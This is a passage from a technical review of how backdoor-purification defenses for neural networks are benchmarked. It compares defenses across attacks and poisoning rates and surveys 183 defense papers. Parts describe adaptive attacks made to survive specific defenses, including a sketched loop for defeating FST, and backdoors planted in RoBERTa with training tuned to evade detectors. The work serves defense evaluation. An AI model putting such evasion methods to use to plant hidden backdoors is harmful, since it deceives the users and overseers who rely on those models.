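| I-BAU | 93.92 / 42.27 | 93.01 / 10.33 | 91.40 / 81.94 |
| FST | 93.47 / 0.68 | 93.51 / 0.30 | 93.44 / 1.71 |

Among the defenses other than FST, ANP has the lowest residual ASR at a 5% poisoning rate and the highest at 0.5%. Its DER falls from 0.946 to 0.497, slightly below the 0.5 that a defender would get by doing nothing.

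Differences in how strongly ANP pruned the models may explain some of this reversal. ANP lowered accuracy by 6 points at a 5% poisoning rate but by only 2.4 points at 0.5%. Since Min and colleagues did not hold its pruning threshold constant, the two results probably come from different parts of its trade-off curve.

The comparison changes if the user can accept only a limited loss of clean accuracy. If the limit is 3 points, ANP loses too much at the 5% poisoning rate. Of the four methods, FT+SAM then has the lowest ASR within the limit at both 5% and 0.5%. If the limit is 4 points, FT+SAM is best at 5% and NGF is best at 0.5%. With the 4-point limit, the ranking still changes between the two rates, but ANP no longer goes from best to worst.

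ANP can also lose accuracy at low poisoning rates, which weaker pruning alone would not explain. Against Blended on GTSRB, it left 97.12% accuracy and no measurable ASR at a 5% poisoning rate, but 87.43% accuracy and 45.07% ASR at 0.5%. ANP does not always lead at 5% either. With VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10, LC's ASR was 40.57% after ANP, compared with 13.69% after FT+SAM.

The averages below are calculated from the individual CIFAR-10 results for BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, SIG and LC, and they show how far the change extends beyond one attack. FE-tuning and FT-init are the two simpler methods that preceded FST.

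| Method | Mean residual ASR at 5% poisoning (%) | At 1% (%) | At 0.5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FST | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.2 |
| FT+SAM | 11.5 | 14.5 | 36.9 |
| NGF | 13.0 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| FE-tuning | 14.1 | 14.2 | 7.2 |
| I-BAU | 30.1 | 10.2 | 24.7 |
| FT-init | 40.2 | 40.4 | 50.3 |

FT+SAM drops from third place to sixth, and FE-tuning rises from fifth to second. ANP's higher average at the 0.5% poisoning rate is almost entirely due to LC, without which it would be 4.6%. FT+SAM's problem is broader, since at that poisoning rate it also leaves attack success rates of 43.04% for BadNets and 61.93% for SIG.

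The individual results are safer to use than the printed averages. Min and colleagues report a mean ASR of 54.46% for I-BAU over all their CIFAR-10 tests, but the 19 results in the same table average about 21%. The printed average makes I-BAU look much worse than FT+SAM, at 22.09%, when the two are nearly equal.

Lowering the poisoning rate does not always make purification harder. When the rate for the Blended attack fell from 5% to 0.5%, ASR after purification dropped from 43.51% to 15.73% for I-BAU and from 21.24% to 10.03% for NGF. ASR before purification fell by only 7 points, so a weaker attack explains little of these drops.

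Chance may also affect these results. Abad and colleagues ran a BadNets test ten times on CIFAR-100 at a 0.5% rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. Min and colleagues report one figure for each combination of attack, rate and defense. An unusual backdoored model would affect every defense in its row of the table, so the LC experiment at 0.5% needs to be repeated with several models before anyone relies on the exact order.

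### Two explanations for the effect

Min and colleagues attribute the failures at low poisoning rates to overlap between the features of triggered and target-class images, which they saw with Blended at a 1% rate but not at 10%. If so, changing the feature extractor should help where linear probing fails. It did for BadNets at 1%, where FE-tuning cut ASR to 3.18% and linear probing left it at 100%. Against LC at the same rate, though, FE-tuning left ASR at 64.97%, so training the extractor is not always enough.

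Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the network less at lower poisoning rates because the network already fits the tuning set. They compared LC models trained at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Before purification, the 5% model classified 99% of the clean tuning images correctly, and the 10% model classified 92%. Fine-tuning then changed the neurons' activations on poisoned images much more in the 10% model.

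This explanation predicts that the initial error on the tuning set determines how much fine-tuning helps. The comparison is a weak test because LC at 10% poisons every image in the target class. If the target is "bird", the network never trains on a clean bird image. A model that got every clean bird wrong and 99% of the other images right would score about 89%. The fall from 99% to 92% could therefore come entirely from the target class, and a dirty-label attack at the same rate might not cause it.

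The dirty-label results suggest that something else is involved. Min and colleagues set aside their tuning images before training the backdoored models, so a model should do about as well on them as on test images. For BadNets, test accuracy was 94.52% at a 1% poisoning rate and 93.11% at 10%. This 1.4-point difference seems too small to explain why linear probing left ASR at 100% in one case and below 5% in the other.

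But distinct features cannot be the whole explanation either. They make it possible for the classifier to stop labeling triggered frogs as birds and still label real birds correctly, but something else has to change the weights. The training loss doesn't penalize the wrong label directly, because the clean tuning images contain no triggers.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tests whether fine-tuning falls short because clean data is scarce. It fine-tunes a model on all the available clean samples, then tracks the loss on clean and triggered images between the original and final weights. The clean loss fell steadily, but the model stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights away from their starting point helped remove the backdoor while preserving clean performance. The direction and distance of the weight change therefore matter, not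 only the fit to clean images. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) reports a similar hypothesis from the work on FT-SAM, that fine-tuning fails because it cannot escape a local minimum.

The two explanations are compatible, and an experiment could measure how much each contributes. A researcher could plant the same dirty-label backdoor at rates of 1% and 10%, then choose tuning sets on which both models start with the same loss. If the initial fit is the main factor, fine-tuning should work about equally well on both models. If overlapping features are the main factor, the 1% backdoor should still be harder to remove.

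Another approach is to keep the number of poisoned images fixed and vary how much their features overlap with those of clean images. Min and colleagues did something close to this with Adaptive-Patch, a relative of Adaptive-Blend. They kept 150 poisoned images and added 150, 300 or 450 "regularization" images, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels to increase the overlap. The ASR after FST rose from 0.28% to 2.21% and then 5.42%, even though the ASR before purification fell from 96.77% to 54.23%. The backdoor became weaker but harder to remove, as the feature explanation predicts. The same test with plain fine-tuning would be more informative, because FST is designed to separate overlapping features.

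Work on training defenses also gives some support to the feature explanation. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defense that adds a branch to the network during training to absorb the backdoor. At a 1% poisoning rate, the defended models had relatively low clean accuracy against the BadNets and Blended attacks. The paper attributes this to weak backdoors, which are harder to distinguish from easily learned benign patterns. At higher rates, the extra branch captured the backdoor faster.

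### Averages on CIFAR-100

Abad and colleagues tested defenses on CIFAR-100 at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with default settings. The table gives each defense's mean ASR and clean accuracy over several attacks and four networks. NAD and I-BAU are purification methods. PDB trains the network with a defensive backdoor that the defender controls, Metasift searches for a clean subset of the training data, and Spectral Signatures filters out suspected poison.

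| Defense | 0.5% poisoning: ASR / accuracy (%) | 1% poisoning: ASR / accuracy (%) | 5% poisoning: ASR / accuracy (%) | 20% poisoning: ASR / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 32.0 / 65.1 | 33.2 / 64.5 | 20.5 / 61.8 | 25.0 / 62.1 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 / 39.4 | 24.6 / 40.2 | 25.9 / 38.6 | 26.2 / 38.2 |
| PDB | 34.3 / 64.6 | 36.7 / 64.8 | 22.0 / 62.2 | 20.7 / 60.5 |
| Metasift | 8.3 / 12.6 | 22.7 / 12.3 | 47.5 / 12.2 | 68.3 / 9.1 |
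| Spectral Signatures | 41.4 / 53.6 | 63.5 / 57.9 | 79.6 / 55.0 | 95.3 / 46.5 |

NAD and PDB have lower ASRs at the two higher poisoning rates, while the ASRs of Metasift and Spectral Signatures rise steadily with the rate. The ASR of I-BAU hardly changes. Metasift has the lowest ASR of the five at 0.5% and the second highest at 20%, but it isn't usable at any of these rates because its accuracy is never above 13%. The same networks average about 80% without an attack or defense. I-BAU also loses about half of the original accuracy.

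The improvement in NAD and PDB is weaker evidence than it seems, because the averages do not cover the same attacks at every poisoning rate. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, cannot poison more than 1% of the CIFAR-100 training data, because each class makes up only 1% of it. The averages for 5% and 20% therefore leave out Narcissus, which was one of the hardest attacks to stop.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Without a defense, Narcissus had a mean ASR of about 69% over the four networks. Suppose NAD left it at that level at the 1% rate, and each of the five attacks counted equally. The other four would then average

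$$\frac{5\times 33.2-68.7}{4}\approx 24.3$$

percent. This is close to NAD's 20.5% at the 5% rate and 25.0% at 20%, so the missing attack could account for most of the apparent improvement. A comparison limited to attacks that work at every rate would avoid the problem.

Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises, which seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 sweeps. Part of the difference comes from the defenses they tested, many of which filter data or inputs instead of repairing a trained model. Undefended attacks also tend to be stronger at higher rates, so higher residual ASR does not necessarily mean that a defense is removing less.

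### Which rates to test

Recent papers still often use a 10% rate, at which simple fine-tuning can work well. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* uses this rate as the standard setting for image classifiers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which studies text classifiers, poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class and calls this a relatively small ratio.

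Results at a 10% poisoning rate in one paper are not directly comparable with results at 5% in another. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) reports that ANP on CIFAR-10 at 10% left an ASR of 39.14% for BadNets and 75.22% for SSBA. Min and colleagues got 0.52% and 1.17% at 5%. Weaker pruning, rather than the higher poisoning rate, is a likely explanation for the higher ASR at 10%, because ANP lost no accuracy in those tests but lost 2 to 3 points in the 5% tests.

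Papers also define the rate differently. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* counts clean-label poison as a share of the target class, so with ten equal classes its rate of 50% means 5% of the whole training set. At 10% of the target class, SIG reached an ASR of 48.18% and another clean-label attack reached 1.78%. Benchmarks can avoid this confusion by reporting the number of poisoned images as well as the percentage.

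Evidence from other kinds of models is mixed. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) compares seven defenses for text classifiers at a low poisoning rate, and only the method it introduces worked. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that three methods for reconstructing triggers in image generators all improved as the rate rose. But *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that ASR after the comparison defenses generally increased as the rate rose from 10% to 50%. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) provides a counterexample on CIFAR-10, where a backdoor designed to be erased later by its attacker was harder to erase at higher poisoning rates.

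At very low poisoning rates, researchers first have to check that there is a backdoor to remove. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks on a vision-language model had an ASR of zero at a 0.1% rate.

The range of rates to test also depends on the attacker. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that someone who can only slip examples into someone else's training data has to keep the rate low to avoid notice, while a malicious model builder can poison as much of the data as they like. Someone who downloads a checkpoint may face either attacker, so a purification benchmark needs to test both low and high rates and report base ASR, residual ASR and clean accuracy separately at each rate.

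## Experiments that vary the attack

A defense can remove one backdoor and leave another almost intact, even if both worked equally well at first and the defender used the same settings. Researchers can test the assumption behind a purification method by holding the defense fixed and changing the attack.

### Backdoors that resist pruning

Pang and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning and adversarial retraining against all eight attacks in TrojanZoo. The table shows how far ASR fell on CIFAR-10. A failed attack still has an ASR of about 10% in TrojanZoo, so a fall of 83 points from BadNets's base ASR of 93.3% amounts to complete removal.

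| Attack | Distinguishing feature | Fine-Pruning: fall in ASR (points) | Adversarial retraining: fall in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed trigger | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| TrojanNN | Trigger activates neurons that clean images rarely use | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| Reflection Backdoor | Trigger looks like a reflection | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Targeted Backdoor | Trigger appears at random positions | 38.0 | 86.2 |
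| Latent Backdoor | Triggered images get the target class's features | 27.6 | 90.1 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | Attacker adds a trigger-detecting module to the network | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding (ABE) | Triggered images get features similar to those of clean images | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| IMC | Attacker optimizes trigger and weights together | 26.9 | 89.7 |

Adversarial retraining removed every backdoor, but Fine-Pruning left much of the backdoor in three cases. To see why, compare what the attackers train the network to do. In BadNets, the trigger *T* is fixed and the attacker adjusts only the weights:

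$$\min_{\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\Theta}(T(x)),\,t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f_{\Theta}(x),\,y)\big]$$

The first term rewards the target label on triggered images, and the second rewards correct labels on clean ones. The objective doesn't specify how the network should get from the trigger to the target label. A few spare neurons are enough, and Fine-Pruning targets those neurons. TrojanNN is even easier for Fine-Pruning because the attacker chooses a trigger that activates rarely used neurons.

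Latent Backdoor replaces the first term with a distance between features:

$$\Delta\big(\phi(\theta;T(x)),\,\bar{\phi}_t\big)$$

Here $\bar{\phi}_t$ is the average feature list of the target class. If the target is "bird", the network has to represent a triggered frog as an average bird. It therefore uses neurons that real birds also activate, and pruning them would make the model worse at recognizing birds.

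IMC keeps the BadNets objective but minimizes it over both the trigger *T* and the network weights Θ. Because the attacker can adapt the trigger to the network, the weights need to change less. Targeted Backdoor also kept more than half of its ASR, possibly because a network that has to recognize a trigger anywhere in the image uses more neurons to do so. Pang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

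They did measure how much the most active neurons differ between clean and triggered images, on a scale from 0 (the same neurons) to 1 (no neurons in common). Before pruning, the score was 0.59 for BadNets, 0.61 for Latent Backdoor and 0.64 for IMC. After pruning, it fell to 0.20 for BadNets but only to 0.37 for Latent Backdoor and 0.38 for IMC. This fits the explanation but only weakly supports it, because triggered images that the network still classifies as birds will activate different neurons from a mixed set of clean images anyway.

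ABE shows that an attack can evade one kind of defense but remain vulnerable to another. To evade defenses that detect unusual features, the attacker trains a second network to distinguish clean from triggered features, and trains the backdoored network to fool it. Fine-Pruning targets inactive neurons instead, and it removed nearly all of the backdoor.

The two attacks that best resisted pruning, IMC and Latent Backdoor, were the easiest for STRIP to catch. STRIP is an input filter that blends each incoming image with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 99% of IMC's triggered images and 91% of Latent Backdoor's, but only 7% of BadNets's. IMC's and Latent Backdoor's triggers are easier to catch because they dominate the blended image. Therefore, no single ranking of attacks from easy to hard will apply to every defense.

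### Why patch triggers make defenses look better

Most defenses in BackdoorBench have a high DER against BadNets. Against Blended, another attack from 2017, most have a low DER on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's control over training, the trigger's visibility and coverage, how the trigger combines with the image, and whether the labels change. BadNets and Blended differ only in visibility and coverage, since BadNets uses a visible patch and Blended uses a faint picture over the whole image.

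The next table shows how much this difference can matter, using individual results from Min and colleagues for residual ASR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy after defense was between 88.5% and 94.4% in every case.

| Defense | BadNets (%) | Blended (%) | WaNet (%) | SSBA (%) | SIG (%) | LC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.76 | 96.18 | 97.39 | 99.42 | 99.97 |
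| ANP | 0.52 | 5.31 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 1.89 | 4.77 |
| I-BAU | 1.84 | 43.51 | 1.20 | 6.76 | 84.97 | 42.27 |
| FT+SAM | 2.99 | 40.80 | 1.51 | 2.69 | 1.96 | 19.34 |
| NGF | 2.58 | 21.24 | 1.12 | 2.57 | 25.53 | 25.02 |
| FE-tuning | 3.70 | 11.19 | 1.12 | 11.21 | 21.66 | 35.68 |
| FT-init | 20.02 | 60.94 | 0.86 | 43.67 | 55.76 | 60.01 |
| FST | 0.00 | 3.07 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Mean of the seven defenses | 4.5 | 26.6 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 27.4 | 26.8 |

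All seven defenses left a higher ASR for Blended than for BadNets, although the two attacks were equally strong before defense. On average, Blended was about as hard to remove as the clean-label attacks SIG and LC. A benchmark that used only BadNets would make six of the defenses look nearly equal, with residual ASRs below 4%. Against Blended, the same six left ASRs ranging from 3% to 44%.

Several defenses are well suited to patch triggers. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers. Pruning works best when a few neurons detect the trigger, and a network can recognize a small square with a handful of early filters. Neither defense helps much when the trigger is a faint picture covering the whole image.

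The stated assumptions don't explain every result, however. SIG adds the same stripes to every image, as I-BAU assumes, but its ASR was still 84.97% after I-BAU. I-BAU reduced WaNet's ASR to 1.20%, even though WaNet violates that assumption. SIG's stripes may exceed I-BAU's size limit because they cover the whole image. Chance or the training settings may also contribute, since SIG's ASR after I-BAU was only 18.33% at a 1% poisoning rate.

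All seven defenses handled WaNet easily, so its backdoor may be fragile in this setup. Min and colleagues had to train the WaNet models at a tenth of the usual learning rate because the attack collapsed at the full rate. A sophisticated trigger does not necessarily make a backdoor hard to remove.

### Narcissus and the cost of removing it

Abad and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-100, averaging over networks and poisoning rates. NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less on simple triggers and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus and at least one other attack survived NAD, since mean ASR after NAD was still 20.5% at a 5% poisoning rate, where the average excludes Narcissus.

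Narcissus had a base ASR of 47% to 84%, depending on the network. Metasift and AIBD, which repairs a trained model, had the lowest ASRs against it, but both methods cut accuracy to single digits. AIBD averaged only 3.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 even without an attack. These low ASRs are therefore weak evidence that the methods can remove Narcissus.

Trap and Replace (TR) offered a more usable compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. It trains the network so that the backdoor ends up in a small part, which the defender then replaces. The defender must control training, so TR wouldn't help someone who has downloaded a finished checkpoint.

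Narcissus violates the assumption that a backdoor's features are separate from the ones the model needs, so its inventors consider some loss of accuracy unavoidable. But an unpoisoned network can recognize the target class well without responding to the trigger. The open problem is how to get from the backdoored weights to such a network with only a small tuning set.

A defense that repairs only the models it flags will leave undetected backdoors in place. Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on sets of ten poisoned models. On several networks, the detectors found successful attacks by BadNets and by AdvDoor, which uses a pattern computed to mislead a network on any image, but they missed successful Narcissus attacks.

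### Attacks designed against a particular defense

An adaptive attacker designs the backdoor to survive a particular defense, as Pang and colleagues did when they adapted IMC to four defenses in TrojanZoo. To evade STRIP, for example, they retrained the model to label images with a faint trigger correctly, so that only a stronger trigger activated the backdoor. STRIP's blending made the trigger fainter, so the blended images lost the target label. STRIP's detection rate fell by more than 85 points for a 6 × 6 trigger.

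Min and colleagues tested FST against an existing attack, Adaptive-Blend, because it increases the overlap between the features that FST has to separate. The poisoning rate and the share of triggered images with correct labels were both 0.3%.

| Defense | CIFAR-10: accuracy / ASR (%) | GTSRB: accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.86 / 83.03 | 96.58 / 92.43 |
| ANP | 92.89 / 3.85 | 91.76 / 25.50 |
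| I-BAU | 91.95 / 15.49 | 91.70 / 0.25 |
| FT+SAM | 93.61 / 42.25 | 98.60 / 60.79 |
| NGF | 93.24 / 28.52 | 98.95 / 50.22 |
| FST | 94.35 / 1.37 | 97.63 / 0.68 |

FST nearly eliminated the backdoor on both datasets with little or no loss of accuracy. With twice as many correctly labeled triggered images on CIFAR-10, residual ASR was only 1.39%, but the accuracy loss rose from 0.5 to 1.8 points.

These results show that overlapping features don't defeat FST, but not how it would do against an attacker who had planned for it. Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend to evade defenses that look for an existing cluster of poisoned images, which is a different task from surviving retraining. FST doesn't need the poisoned images to be separate already, because it changes the network to separate them.

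Min and colleagues also tested their own version of Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, with patch and blended triggers. FST reduced ASR to 0.73% or less in all six cases. The original code wasn't available, and the backdoored models had only 88% to 90% accuracy, so a better implementation might be a harder test. This attack, too, predates FST, and it is designed to hide triggered images from defenses that examine features.

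A direct test would put FST inside the attacker's training loop. The attacker could repeatedly run a few steps of FST on a copy of the model, measure whether the trigger still works, and adjust the original weights so that the trigger survives. The attacker could also train the feature extractor so that the trigger works with many different classifiers, since FST relies on moving the classifier away from its old weights. Latent Backdoor already ties the trigger to the features instead of the final classifier, so it is a natural attack to try first.

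### How hard the attacker trains the backdoor

Two backdoors with the same trigger can also differ because the attacker trained one network longer or more aggressively than the other. The clearest evidence comes from language models and concerns detection rather than purification. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and varied how intensively they trained it.

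The default setting used a 3% poisoning rate and stopped training when the attack success rate reached 70%. "Aggressive" training used five times the learning rate and continued for 200 epochs. "Conservative" training used a 0.5% poisoning rate and half the default learning rate, and also stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. The experiment covered three detectors, two datasets and three kinds of trigger, for 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In one case, the share of backdoored models that a detector caught fell from 100% to 0%.

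Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger by following the gradient of the loss. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so the surrounding gradients do little to guide the search. Conservative training leaves gradients that the search can follow, but it also weakens the model's response to the real trigger. In one example, the loss on the real trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training, so a detector might find the trigger and not recognize it.

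I-BAU, Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF also depend on a gradient search, so training intensity could affect purification too. But Yan and colleagues did not repair any models, and a backdoor that is hard to detect may still be easy to remove by fine-tuning. Their conservative setting also changed the poisoning rate and learning rate together, so their separate effects are unknown. A purification benchmark could test whether training intensity matters by training the same backdoor for different lengths of time and comparing residual ASRs.

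### Choosing the attacks for a test set

Adding more attacks doesn't necessarily make a benchmark more demanding. In the classification by Wu and colleagues, the low-frequency attack LF has the same properties as Blended, and TrojanNN has the same properties as Blind. Abad and colleagues recommend attacks that are hard to detect in different places, such as the image, the network's features or its weights. For example, WaNet is hard to detect in the image but not in the features, and Adaptive-Blend is the reverse.

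The table suggests a set in which each attack tests a different assumption.

| Property to cover | Example | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed patch | BadNets | None in particular, but a useful baseline |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | Blended | The trigger is small |
| Different change to each image | SSBA, WaNet | One added pattern can expose the backdoor |
| Correct labels and a trigger like the target class | Narcissus | Backdoor features are separate from useful ones |
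| Some triggered images with correct labels | Adaptive-Blend | Triggered images form their own group |
| Attacker trains the features directly | Latent Backdoor | The backdoor uses spare neurons |
| Attacker optimizes trigger and weights together | IMC | The backdoor requires a conspicuous change to the network |
| Attacker includes the defense in training | Adapted IMC | Whatever the tested defense relies on |

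A benchmark should include easy attacks as well as difficult ones, because a defense that stops a difficult attack can still fail against an easy one. Abad and colleagues found that one defense, which filters the training data by clustering, left BadNets, an easy attack, with an ASR of 93.8%. The benchmark should also run each attack at several poisoning rates, since the rate can change which defense looks best.

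Attacks with a low base ASR belong in a separate table. Narcissus works well on CIFAR-100, but without any defense its ASR was below 0.2% on MNIST and below 2% on ImageNet-1K. Averaging in those results would credit every defense with stopping an attack that had already failed.

A low base ASR can also hide a defense's failure. On GTSRB, ANP cut the ASR of Blended at a 0.5% poisoning rate almost in half, from 86.10% to 45.07%. SIG at a 0.15% poisoning rate ended with a similar ASR, 49.25%, but it had started there, and the model's accuracy did not change either.

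Leaving out weak attacks can also leave a whole type of attack untested. On Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues reported only BadNets, Blended and SSBA because the other attacks had base ASRs below 20%. This was reasonable, but all three change labels, so the results give no evidence about clean-label attacks on that dataset. Reporting the excluded attacks in a separate table would show this gap, as well as which attacks need a stronger trigger or better training before they can test a defense.

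## What 183 published defense papers tested

Most published evaluations use a much narrower range of attacks than that. Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defenses, published between 2018 and 2025 at four leading security conferences (IEEE S&P, NDSS, ACM CCS and USENIX Security) and five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and CVPR). For each paper, they recorded the datasets, networks, attacks and scores, the resources the defender needs, and whether the paper considered an adaptive attacker. They left out journals and smaller conferences.

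### The main counts

Papers typically use three datasets, one to three kinds of network and one to five attacks, and compare the new defense with five or six older ones. Over 73% evaluate on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and about 20% use ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% use *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but that seems inconsistent with three datasets being typical.

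The most popular attacks are old. BadNets and Blended, the two most common, both date from 2017. Abad and colleagues list SIG as the newest of the top five and date it to 2021, but Barni and colleagues published it in 2019. The newest of the five most popular comparison defenses is ABL, from 2021.

About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, about 5% report run time, and about 80% come with source code. The table shows three of the counts by type of conference.

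| Share of papers that | AI conferences (%) | Security conferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Report ASR | 65 | 80 |
| Report clean accuracy | 48 | 39 |
| Consider an adaptive attacker | 55 | 67 |

If a paper doesn't report clean accuracy, readers can't place its defense on a trade-off curve, calculate its DER, or check whether it stayed within an accuracy budget. They also can't tell whether the defense repaired the model or ruined it. The share of papers that report both ASR and clean accuracy is between 19% (80 + 39 − 100) and 39% at security conferences, and between 13% and 48% at AI conferences.

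These figures probably make purification research look worse than it is, because the survey also covers detection. A method that only flags suspicious models or images doesn't change the weights, so there is less reason to report clean accuracy, and papers on such methods usually give detection rates instead. Abad and colleagues don't count purification papers separately, but they classify 160 of the papers by where the defense operates, and their percentages imply that about 76 of these defenses work on the model's parameters. Some of those only inspect the parameters, so purification papers may well be a minority of the sample.

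### Sixteen defenses under common conditions

Abad and colleagues also ran their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus). They tested the four poisoning rates and a rate of zero, which shows what each defense does to a clean model.

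They chose defenses that had working public code, covered different categories and were fairly recent. The paper gives the number of defenses as 16 in some places and 15 in others. This may be because its list has 16 methods in 15 rows, with I-BAU and BAN sharing a row.

Only three of the 16, NAD, I-BAU and AIBD, are tested as purification methods. The experiments use Neural Cleanse and BAN only as detectors and omit plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP, FT-SAM and FST. They are therefore better evidence of how backdoor defenses in general respond when conditions change than of which purification method is best.

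The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. That total excludes timeouts and the runs of two detectors. Some ImageNet-1K runs hit limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. AIBD, PDB and a clustering defense did not finish within 10 hours. Defenders need to know the run time before choosing a method, but about 95% of the surveyed papers contain no information about it. Run time can also depend on whether the model has a backdoor, since some defenses ran faster on clean models and others ran slower.

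### Variation between runs

When Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets test ten times, as mentioned earlier, ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses, while clean accuracy was mostly stable. This makes a ranking from a single run unreliable. Suppose two defenses have true average residual ASRs of 30% and 35%, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, the larger of the two figures quoted earlier for Fine-Pruning in TrojanZoo. If the variation is roughly normal and independent, the probability that the worse defense looks better after *n* runs of each is

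$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{5}{9.3\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 35% for one run and 11% for ten. With a dozen defenses in the table, the one at the top is also likely to have been lucky, so its score will tend to get worse when someone repeats the test.

Repeating an experiment a few times may not be enough. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) compares defenses for intrusion detectors that several organizations train jointly. On one dataset, a pilot with three random seeds suggested a large, significant difference between defenses, but the difference disappeared with six seeds. On another dataset, the ASR of one defense rose from 36% to 48% when the number of seeds doubled.

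Running a defense ten times on the same backdoored model captures only the randomness of the defense. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images to poison also affects the results, so a full repetition has to start by poisoning the data again.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) repeated plain fine-tuning eleven times against BackdoorBench's BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, and ASR fell to 5% or less every time. In the paper's own setup, which used a 5% poisoning rate and a slightly different network, ASR fell that low in only one of eight repetitions and averaged 37% after fine-tuning, compared with 1.5% in the BackdoorBench setup. Results that agree closely across repeated runs can therefore still be a poor guide to results under other conditions.

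### A consistency score that rewards failure

Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) to measure how much a defense's ASR changes between datasets. For each experiment, meaning one combination of settings other than the dataset, they average the ASR over the datasets and measure how far each dataset's ASR lies from that average. MADS is the mean of these distances over *E* experiments and *K* datasets:

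$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{EK}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\text{ASR}_{e,k}-\mu_e\right|,\qquad \mu_e=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{ASR}_{e,k}$$

Suppose a defense leaves ASRs of 5%, 25% and 60% on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The average is 30%, and the three ASRs differ from it by 25, 5 and 30 points. MADS is the mean of those differences, 20 points. A lower score means more consistent results across datasets.

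But a defense can get a good MADS from consistently bad results. One that damages every model so badly that it never outputs the target class has an ASR of zero on every dataset, and so a perfect MADS of zero. A defense that does nothing can also score well. The undefended BadNets attack on ResNet-18 had average ASRs of 99.9% on MNIST, 97.4% on CIFAR-100 and 79.7% on ImageNet-1K, which gives a MADS of 8.4. That is better than the score of the defense in the example, even though that defense lowers ASR on all three datasets.

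Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the published MADS scores closest to zero, but Abad and colleagues point out that the first two ruined clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K and PDB failed there altogether. MADS is therefore useful only for comparing defenses that already have acceptable ASR and clean accuracy on every dataset.

### The argument over default settings

Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default hyperparameters in its official code. They found that most authors had chosen these values by experiment and gave no clear procedure for choosing them in a new situation. They call defaults the only fair and realistic option, but concede that using them probably made several defenses look worse than they could be.

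The best settings for a defense can differ greatly between datasets. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) searched for them separately on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best learning rate for NAD was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 on ImageNet, a factor of 20. Fine-Pruning worked best with 96% of channels pruned on CIFAR-10 and 73% on ImageNet. A default that suits small images could easily ruin a network trained on large ones.

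*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) introduces TSBD, a defense that resets suspicious weights and then fine-tunes the model. Its results show that the workable range of learning rates can be narrow even on CIFAR-10. TSBD had its lowest average ASR at the default learning rate of 0.01. At 0.1 it lost a lot of accuracy, and at 0.001 it kept the most accuracy but failed against Blended and another strong attack.

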